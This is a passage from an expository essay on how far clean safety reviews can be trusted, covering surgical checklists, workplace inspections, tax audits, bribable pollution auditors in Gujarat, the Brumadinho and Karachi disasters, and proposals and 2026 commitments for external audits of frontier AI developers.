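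That result should be treated with caution. Before the trials, the average was about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births, so a reduction of 9.8 would be remarkably large, and the confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 18.5. Observers watched births in both groups, so their presence alone can't explain the difference, but it may have made staff who had a checklist more likely to use it.

Many of the improved practices also come too late to prevent a stillbirth. The checklist greatly increased how often staff took a newborn's temperature, for example. Measuring a mother's blood pressure can help prevent a stillbirth, but only if somebody who sees a dangerous reading can treat her. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge a missing link between the changes in what staff did and the lower stillbirth rate.

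### Items that force an action and items that attest to one

Some checklist items are easier than others to complete without making anyone safer. Completing an action item is itself the safety step. For example, when a surgeon tells the team how much bleeding to expect, the team has been warned. An attestation item asks someone to confirm that a step happened at another time, so they can answer from habit or on trust.

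| Surgical item | Kind | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives their name and role | Action | Nobody listens |
| The surgeon describes the critical steps | Action | The description is too vague to help |
| The patient has had antibiotics within the hour | Attestation | Someone assumes that a colleague gave them |
| The pulse oximeter is working | Attestation | Nobody looks at the screen |
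| The sponge count is complete | Attestation | Someone confirms a count that nobody finished |

A checklist item that only asks staff to confirm a step was done can still prompt them to act if it comes while there is time to correct a mistake. This is why the antibiotics question on a surgical checklist comes before the first cut. The question would work better if the anaesthetist had to name the drug and read out the time of the dose, because a habitual "yes" would no longer be enough.

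Haynes and colleagues' six safety steps fit this distinction fairly well. Oral confirmation of the patient's identity and the surgical site, which the team completes by speaking, rose from 54% of patients to 92%. For patients likely to lose a lot of blood, the checklist includes a check that staff have put in suitable lines for fluids. The share of these patients who had the lines rose only from 58% to 63%, which could be due to chance. The increase for antibiotics fell between these two.

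But the pattern isn't proof. At one hospital, placement of the lines for fluids rose from 32% to 100%, so an attestation item can change practice where people take it seriously. Haynes and colleagues also couldn't measure how often teams did the introductions and briefings, which are the clearest action items on the list.

Action items are most reliable when work can't continue until they are done. CERN's electronics block new beam from entering the collider until the daily checks are done, so nobody can complete that item just by ticking a box. A hospital could come close to this by having a nurse hold back the scalpel until the team has finished its time-out.

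Software companies use checklists before release too. One of the best known is the *Application Security Verification Standard*, from the non-profit OWASP, which published version 5.0 in 2025. It contains about 350 requirements, most of which are things for a tester to verify about a program.

One requirement is that the program checks new passwords against a list of at least 3,000 common ones. A tester can try to open an account with a very common password and see whether the program refuses it. The requirement is an action item if the tester makes the attempt, but a tester who only asks the developer leaves the same tick. Requiring a record of the refused attempt would show which of the two the tester did.

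Another requirement is that the program's documentation sets deadlines for updating outside components with known security flaws. A tester can confirm this by finding the right paragraph, even if the company has ignored its own deadlines for years. The standard makes up for that by also requiring that no component has passed its deadline. A company could go further and have its release system block any version with an overdue component. Developers who knew about the block would have a strong reason to update components early, and the final check would then usually find nothing.

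## Whether people behave more safely after an inspection or audit finds nothing

Developers who know that a release check will block overdue components have a reason to update them early. Once their program has passed, they may keep up the habit or relax. People who think reviews work by changing behaviour would expect even a clean review to leave developers somewhat more careful, while sceptics would expect complacency. To test these predictions, researchers must separate reviews that found something from those that didn't, because an average over both could hide an improvement in one group and a decline in the other.

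### Inspections of dangerous workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs, after conversion from the logarithmic scale that the published intervals appear to use.

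In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the team counted injuries from insurance claims rather than firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries may rise after a visit even if the workplace is no more dangerous. The improvement in the insurance data lasted at least five years.

Levine and colleagues didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Because this made the study not quite a randomised trial, the US Department of Labor rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

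The 9.4% is also an average over all the inspected firms, whatever the inspectors found. If half the firms had violations and only those firms improved, their injuries would have fallen by about 19% and the clean inspections would have had no effect. Levine suggests that firms may have corrected violations, learned from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Only the last two could apply to a firm with no violations.

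### Inspections that end without a penalty

American researchers usually sort inspections by whether they led to a penalty, though inspectors can find a minor fault and impose no fine. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, report that penalties coincided so often with serious violations that either measure gave similar results. An inspection without a penalty is therefore roughly one that found nothing serious.

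Inspections that find nothing seem to change little. Gray and Scholz's *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* covers 6,842 large factories from 1979 to 1985. (OSHA is the US federal workplace safety agency.) Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection with a penalty, but inspections without one had no apparent effect. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, found a similar contrast among Pennsylvania manufacturers, where inspections with penalties cut injuries by 19–24% a year.

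*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) drew on 43 studies. *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), a summary from Tompa's employer, the Institute for Work & Health, describes strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

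In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, however, Mischke and colleagues called the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence low in quality. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces, but the results varied greatly between studies. At least three of the 12 counted only inspections that ended in a penalty, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about inspections that found nothing.

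The penalty effect also shrank over time, from 19% in the early 1980s to 11% around 1990 and then to a statistically insignificant 1%, according to *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979 to 1998*. The researchers couldn't fully explain the decline.

Comparing penalised and unpenalised workplaces can exaggerate the effect of penalties, because a bad run of accidents may prompt a complaint, an inspection and a fine, and injuries usually drop after a bad run anyway. Workplaces that pass also have less to fix. If a careful firm passes and stays careful, its injury rate won't change. These results therefore give no sign that clean inspections make workplaces more careful or cause widespread complacency.

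The behavioural view better explains what happens after a penalty. Mendeloff and Gray asked whether employers only correct the violations that inspectors cite, or whether an inspection shocks managers into paying more attention to safety in general. They studied factories with fewer than 250 workers between 1992 and 1998. After penalty inspections, injuries from exertion, such as lifting and repetitive motion, fell most, even though OSHA's standards did not address them. General attention to safety can explain this more easily than the correction of cited violations can. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, also found that penalty inspections affected injuries unrelated to any standard.

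On this account, managers react because the inspector's findings surprise them. A clean result confirms what most managers already believed, so they have little reason to change anything.

### Clean tax audits

Tax offices keep good records of audits that find nothing, and some choose people for audit at random. Economists have proposed several reasons why people might pay less tax after passing an audit. One is the "bomb-crater effect", named after First World War soldiers who sheltered in craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to hit the same spot. Taxpayers may think another audit is unlikely so soon.

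People may also learn from passing an audit how much auditors miss. Someone who hid cash income and still passed now knows that the tax office didn't find it. Honest taxpayers don't learn this, so the mechanism should matter only among people who passed despite an error.

Students playing tax games in laboratories often declare less income right after an audit. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) looked for the same reaction in the records of a British programme that selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random. Auditors completed about 35,000 of the audits. More than half of the returns were correct, and 36% understated the tax due.

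On average, audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The increase came to £1,230 each, on top of the about £830 that the audit recovered. But all of the increase came from people whose returns contained errors. Four years later, they were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report higher tax than before the audit. People who passed did not change their reporting on average.

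Among taxpayers who had made errors, the improvement after an audit lasted for pensions, which barely change from year to year, but faded quickly for dividends and self-employment income. Fear of another audit doesn't seem to be the main reason, because its effect should have faded at the same speed for every kind of income. Advani and colleagues conclude that the tax office learns from an audit what a person earns, which makes steady income hard to hide again. This knowledge doesn't force any change when a return is already correct.

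Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, had studied a smaller set of British random audits and found instead that people who passed became less compliant. But they compared these people with unaudited taxpayers in general, many of whom would have failed an audit.

Suppose everyone has a one in three chance of underpaying tax in any year, and audits have no effect. Nobody who passes an audit underpaid that year, but a third of them underpay the next. Among unaudited people, a third underpay in both years. A researcher comparing the two trends would wrongly conclude that passing an audit makes people less honest. Advani and colleagues avoided this error by comparing people who passed with others who would pass a later audit.

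Hebous, Jia and colleagues studied random audits of miscellaneous deductions, such as home-office costs, on Norwegian tax returns in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2020). People with errors claimed 12% less the next year and 5% less in the fifth year. People whose audits found no errors did not significantly change their claims. The plausible first-year change for this group ranges from a 7% fall to a 4% rise, so a large drop in honesty is unlikely.

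This does not prove that nobody relaxed. Some of those who passed may never have known about the audit, because they had already sent in all the necessary documents. And when Hebous and colleagues matched audited people more closely with unaudited ones, those who passed claimed slightly more in all six later years, though only the last of these increases came close to statistical significance.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the United States. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, compared 2,453 audited self-employed people with 6,922 who had no audit. A year later, people whose auditors had assessed extra tax reported 64% more income than similar unaudited people, while those with no extra assessment reported 15% less. After three years, the first group reported 44% more and the second 21% less.

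| Study | How the tax office chose people | After an audit that found an error | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemmell and Ratto (UK) | At random | More compliant | Less compliant |
| Advani and colleagues (UK) | At random | More likely to report higher tax | No detectable change |
| Hebous and colleagues (Norway) | At random | Deductions 12% lower after a year | No detectable change |
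| Beer and colleagues (US) | Mostly by suspected risk | Income 64% higher after a year | Income 15% lower after a year |

To address the weakness in Gemmell and Ratto's comparison, Beer and colleagues matched each group of audited people with its own set of unaudited people, using factors such as income, profitability and the tax office's risk score. But they couldn't tell which of the unaudited people would have passed an audit, so some of the apparent fall may still come from people who had an honest year and then went back to normal. The 15% estimate is also less certain than the 64% one. Beer and colleagues estimated it in twelve ways, and only five results were significant at the 5% level, although ten were after three years.

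A later American study, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to the idea that people learn from weak audits how little auditors see. It compared audits in person with audits by post, which are narrower and cost about a tenth as much. Prompt audits in person raised the tax people reported by 42% over two years, while prompt postal audits lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. But postal audits that began after people had filed their next return raised reported tax by 26%, so narrowness alone can't explain the fall. These figures also don't separate people who passed the audit from those who failed.

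The two studies with random audits and better comparisons deserve the most weight, and neither found a clear change among people who passed. The American results are a reason to worry about complacency when a review is targeted and those who pass may be hiding something.

### From tax returns to safety defects

The bomb-crater effect, in which people evade more tax just after an audit, requires somebody who already wants to break a rule and holds back for fear of getting caught. Most safety defects, unlike tax evasion, are not deliberate. An engineer who doesn't know about a cracked weld can't decide to hide it because the inspector has just left.

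Some safety failures result from choices that save money or time, such as postponing maintenance or skipping a slow check. A factory manager who watches an inspector walk past a blocked fire exit learns that inspectors can miss violations, much as a taxpayer does when an audit misses hidden cash. The tax evidence is a reasonable guide to such choices, although a factory owner, unlike a successful tax evader, bears some of the harm from an accident.

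The Norwegian audits are the closest example of honest mistakes. Fewer than 1% of the audited people received a penalty, and the rules on deductions were easy to misunderstand. People who failed the audit had tended to claim less in other years than people who passed, which would be odd if they habitually cheated. Hebous and colleagues think the people who failed improved at least partly because the audit taught them the rules. If so, honest people need to learn of a specific mistake to improve, and an audit that finds nothing doesn't identify one.

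Sceptics worry most that a clean safety test may persuade honest people that a hazard isn't there, and so make them less careful. Boeing's engineers, for example, had nothing to hide when they relied on the nail test of the 787 battery, and had no need to think about when the next test would come. Studies of taxpayers can't show how often this happens, because a clean tax audit doesn't persuade anyone that evasion is harmless.

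### Expecting a review and having passed one

These comparisons don't measure the effect of expecting a review. The Californian firms that weren't inspected and the British taxpayers who weren't audited knew that they could be. If that possibility makes everyone more careful, it affects the reviewed and unreviewed groups equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Levine acknowledges that the Californian study doesn't measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

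Suppose a factory would have 12 injuries a year without inspectors, and the prospect of a visit keeps the number at 10. After a clean inspection it still has 10, and so do neighbouring factories that weren't inspected. A researcher would correctly report that passing the inspection had no effect, even though the inspection programme was preventing two injuries a year at every factory. The programme will keep preventing these injuries only if inspectors continue to visit, including at factories where they find nothing.

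Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, tried to separate the effect of a likely inspection from the effect of an actual one. For each factory, they estimated how likely inspections were at similar factories and recorded whether inspectors had come. Both affected accidents, and they predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Tompa's review found that the chance of an inspection was less effective than an actual penalty. But a small effect on every workplace could still prevent more injuries than a large effect on the few that inspectors fine.

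A review can also improve safety before it ends, so a clean result may follow a real improvement even if passing changes nothing afterwards. A factory that knows the date of its inspection can repair its machine guards the week before. A surgical checklist prevents mistakes during the review itself, such as when a team member notices that the patient has not been given antibiotics. British taxpayers, by contrast, could not take special care over the return being audited, because they heard about the audit only after filing.

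### A false sense of security

Complacency after a clean review is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In *False Sense of Security* (2018), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman discusses how every precaution that people know about also gives them a reason to feel safer. If they feel safer by more than the precaution protects them, they may neglect other precautions they still need.

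Sandman has collected examples of the accusation that precautions make people careless for decades, and finds that people mostly make it against precautions they already dislike. Both sides of the gun debate use it, gun-control campaigners against owning a gun and gun-rights campaigners against banning them. In 2014 California repealed a rule that food workers must wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves made them careless. Because people use the accusation so selectively, it needs evidence in each case.

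Some evidence suggests that people take less care when they feel protected. Sandman cites a 2017 study in which 41% of health workers with a flu-like illness went to work anyway. The figure was 45% among those vaccinated against flu and 29% among the unvaccinated. Vaccinated workers may have assumed that they couldn't have flu, although the vaccine is usually less than 50% effective. But they may also have had milder symptoms, or jobs that made it harder to stay at home.

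Other evidence points the opposite way. People who have a flu vaccination every year take more of the other recommended precautions than people who don't. Sandman suggests that the same worry leads them to do both, and that taking one precaution convinces them the risk is serious. But like the comparison about going to work ill, this one doesn't show how a vaccination changes any one person's behaviour, because cautious people may do more of everything.

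Being frank about a precaution's limits may reduce the danger. Sandman's colleague Jody Lanard and a group of officials tested bird flu messages on staff at a Malaysian hotel. Some heard that hand-washing worked marvellously. Those who heard that it was "not all that great" but the best protection available said they would wash their hands more. Sandman doesn't regard a few informal groups as proof, but the result suggests that safety reviewers can admit what they didn't check, as the auditors of CERN's detectors did, without leading people to ignore them.

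Some relaxation after a clean review is reasonable, because the system is less likely to be defective. How much is too much depends on how reliably the reviewers catch defects. In the earlier example, 10% of systems are defective, and a defective one has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year. Suppose each system also has a monitor that would stop 90% of accidents. With the monitor and no review, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. A clean result from reviewers who catch 80% of defects lowers it to about 1 in 46,000. If the owner then switches off the monitor, the risk rises to about 1 in 4,600, roughly twice the risk before the review.

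With these reviewers, removing a safeguard after a clean review raises the estimated risk of an accident by more than the clean result lowered it if the safeguard would have stopped more than 78% of accidents. With reviewers who catch only 10% of defects, that threshold falls to 9%.

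## Whether an auditor can find a defect and will report it

How far an owner can safely relax after a clean report depends on the reviewers' detection rate, which can be poor even among experts. An auditor needs access to the place or record where a defect would show, the skill to recognise it, and the willingness to report it to the people who rely on the result.

Suppose auditors see evidence of 80% of defects, recognise 90% of those, and report 50% of the ones they recognise. Their detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 systems were defective. These auditors would report 36 of the defective systems and pass the other 64, so a system that passed would still have a 6.6% chance of being defective.

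| Auditors | Access | Skill | Willingness | Detection rate | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% | 6.6% |
| Perfectly trained | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Willing to report everything | 80% | 90% | 100% | 72% | 3.0% |

Extra training hardly helps these auditors, because they would still report only half of what they found. It would not have helped GS Yuasa's battery inspectors much either, because they lacked access to scans fine enough to show small debris.

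The 50% is also an average. An auditor who wants to keep a client may report missing signs and untidy records but stay silent about a fault that would close the factory. A report with a dozen minor findings is therefore weak evidence that the auditor would have reported a serious one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have measured auditors' willingness to report most directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The medium-sized polluters in the study use private firms, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator.

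Under the court's safeguards, members of an audit team need degrees in relevant sciences, and the team must renew its certificate every two years. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and factories as saying that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly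 as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. For 2009 and 2010, these plants had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
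- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

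The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both sets of rules.

Measurements of soot and dust from boiler chimneys gave the clearest evidence. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and they placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor covering up for a client has no reason to hide a good result, so some auditors had probably written down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

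Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%.

| Readings at the plants | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
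| Implied detection rate | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was over it | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows are approximate because they assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. On these figures, a clean reading lowered the chance of excess pollution only from 44% to 34% under the old rules, but from 38.5% to 8% under the new rules.

Lack of skill can't explain much of the gap, because many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Advance notice doesn't explain the gap either, because auditors booked their visits to both groups of plants, so plants in either group could have run their filters only for the day.

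The higher fee makes the result harder to interpret. It gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off, but it also paid for sampling that some had been skipping. Auditors had therefore failed to report some defects because they had not looked for them, and others despite having seen them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They suspect that the rules depend on each other. With back-checks alone, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency, and with a flat fee alone, a plant could still bribe the auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence for linking pay to accuracy.

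The Gujarat auditors became much more honest within two years when somebody changed who paid them and started checking their work. Some psychologists had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The same kind of conflict may affect credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

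About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured the plants' pollution. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in waste water and came largely from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group affect the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

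The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points. Duflo and colleagues attribute this small increase to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the strongest reason to cut back, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to do so.

Plants presumably reduced their pollution because they expected a bad report to reach a regulator that could punish them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities such as electricity at about one plant in ten. A similar reform might achieve much less where nobody acts on the reports.

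### The Brumadinho dam

Disasters can't show how often clean reports are false, as the Gujarat experiment did, but their investigators sometimes find out what an auditor knew.

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil. The flood of mud killed 270 people. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale, and the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

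Vale's lawyers commissioned four engineers to explain the collapse. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes it as sudden. The causes the panel found included poor internal drainage and intense rain (Claims Journal, 2019). Water weakened the waste until it behaved like a liquid.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported problems with the drainage in March 2018, but its recommendations had little effect. TÜV SÜD's employees also noticed during an inspection that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, a measure of its safety margin. Instead of refusing to issue the declaration, they used a new and faulty calculation method under which the dam could pass.

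TÜV SÜD defends the declaration by saying it described the dam's condition when the company sent it to Vale, and points out that a very comprehensive report went with it.

If the Resource Centre's account is right, the inspectors had enough access and skill to find the shortfall but were unwilling to report it. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change methods, so the change alone doesn't prove bad faith. If the inspectors sincerely trusted the new method, their failure was one of skill. But they apparently turned to it only after the old method had produced an unwelcome result. An engineer who accepts the first method that gives a pass is acting much like the *Deepwater Horizon* crew, who repeated a failed pressure test until they got a reading they could accept.

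The subsidiary reported a drainage weakness about ten months before the collapse, but the warning did not prevent it. The expert panel later listed that weakness among the causes. Better auditors could not have helped if the people who received the warning didn't fix the drains. TÜV SÜD's defence also shows why it matters which document people read. A declaration of stability is a yes-or-no statement, so someone who saw only the declaration would learn nothing about the doubts behind it.

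The courts are still examining who was responsible. Federal prosecutors in Brazil have brought charges that include 270 counts of aggravated homicide (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *TÜV SÜD Vale criminal lawsuit re Brumadinho dam collapse filed in Brazil*). Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation by early 2027. In a civil court in Munich, some 1,400 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD for about €600 million, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026).

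### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A subcontractor in Karachi had carried out the audit for RINA. The dates come from *Q & A* (2012), a statement by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard.

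In 2018 survivors, unions and campaign groups filed a complaint against RINA. Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) gives both sides. The complainants allege that the auditors recorded several safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment. They say that doors were in fact locked, routes were blocked and the only available extinguisher didn't work. They also accuse the auditors of missing an illegally built floor and a broken fire alarm.

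RINA replies that the factory met the standard when the auditors examined it, about two months before the fire. It says photographs taken afterwards show conditions substantially different from those at the time of the audit.

Both sides could be partly right about the exits, since a manager can unlock the doors and clear the corridors for an auditor's visit. The extra floor is harder to explain this way, because a factory is unlikely to have added a whole floor in two months. However, an auditor who saw it might not have known it was illegal without checking the building permits.

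The complainants allege that no auditor from RINA or its subcontractor visited the factory, but a press report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* mentions two inspectors who did.

Auditors who did visit may not have learned much from the staff. The Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, which campaigns for workers to monitor their own conditions, cites interviews in which workers told the *New York Times* that they had been forced to lie to foreign buyers' auditors. *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a human rights group that joined the complaint, says that factory owners often know the date of such audits in advance and that auditors often don't interview workers off-site, where they could speak freely.

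Lack of access is therefore the most likely reason the audit failed. Nobody may have visited, or managers may have prepared the building and the workers beforehand. But if auditors saw locked doors and recorded them as open, they were unwilling to report what they found. The audit report might show which happened, but RINA has said it can't release the report for legal reasons.

ECCHR also blames the market for audits. Retailers demand certificates but press factories for low prices, which gives factories a reason to look for a lenient auditor instead of paying for improvements. Auditors who compete for these clients have a reason to keep their standards and costs low. ECCHR was arguing a case against RINA and doesn't count false reports, but Duflo and colleagues found the same incentives in Gujarat and reported figures.

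The complaint went to the Italian National Contact Point, a government office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD's record, which mistakenly places the factory in Bangladesh, the complainants signed a settlement after mediation but RINA refused to. In 2020 the office recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the families, without implying liability, and improve its certification in high-risk countries. RINA did not agree to publish the mediator's report, according to the office's *Italy* (2020).

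For years, a criminal case in Pakistan treated the Baldia factory fire as arson. Dawn's *After SC verdict, families of Baldia factory fire victims seek answers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted the two men convicted of starting it, because nobody had seen them do so. The acquittals don't show whether the audit was sound, because workers need usable exits however a fire starts.

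After the fire, Social Accountability International temporarily suspended new certificates in Pakistan and arranged unannounced fire inspections at factories already certified there. Surprise visits make defects easier to find because managers have no time to prepare, but they do less to ensure that a lenient auditor reports them.

### How much AI auditors can see

Companies that build advanced AI are beginning to hire outside auditors. Access is a particular problem for these auditors because much of the information they need is secret, including how a company trained its systems and how it decides whether to release them.

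*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments have relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that allow more access usually do so under private contracts, and can then influence when the assessors work, what they examine and what they publish. An assessor who is willing to report a defect may therefore have no right to tell the public.

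Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of "frontier" developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true, and would compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would include systems the company uses only internally, since these can also do harm.

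Because such audits could range from a brief look to a deep investigation, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What a clean report would show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and look mainly at particular systems | They found no problem in those systems, provided that the company's information was accurate and complete | The most that anyone does now; recommended for all frontier developers |
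| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | They found no problem in a wider search that depended less on the company's word | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures | They found no problem even after testing much of what the company told them | Not yet feasible |
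| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough access to rule out significant deception | They found no problem, and the company did not mislead them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors may need information about a model's inner workings, its training, and the company's use of computing power, as well as records of management decisions and interviews with staff. The higher the assurance level (AAL), the more of this they need. Records of computing power could reveal, for example, that a company had trained a large model it hadn't mentioned. If a company successfully conceals a defect, an AAL-1 auditor has almost no chance of finding it, however skilled and honest the auditor is.

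Companies have fair reasons to limit access, since an auditor might leak a trade secret or a description of a weakness that attackers could use. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. One compromise is to let a few of the auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another is to have an AI system summarise documents that the company won't hand over, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

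A report that finds no defect in an AI system can go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind a conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically if an assumption fails. CERN's auditors listed five assumptions on which their verdict depended.

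Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, such as Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it matters less for the levels, which make it easier for a customer to see when an audit was shallow.

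### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an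 independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Each company hires its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules, and pays the auditor unless somebody else provides the money. The auditor assesses whether the company's safety controls work. But the company will still be settling its minimum standards for those controls in the month after it has to hire the auditor, so it will have a large say in what counts as a pass. A clean report would show that the controls did what the company intended in the areas the auditor examined. It would not show that the models are safe if the controls were too lax or did not cover the right dangers.

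Desai (2026), the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped to design its controls, or agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for a wider endorsement.

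Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from Desai's proposals, which include minimum qualifications for auditors, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. The criticism still seems right. QinetiQ, for example, was formally an independent adviser when it approved the Nimrod safety case. Desai also warns that smaller developers might be unable to afford the process, which is a reason not to make every audit as deep as possible.

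### The Illinois law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Developers covered by the law cannot skip a year, whereas a company can withdraw from the White House accord.

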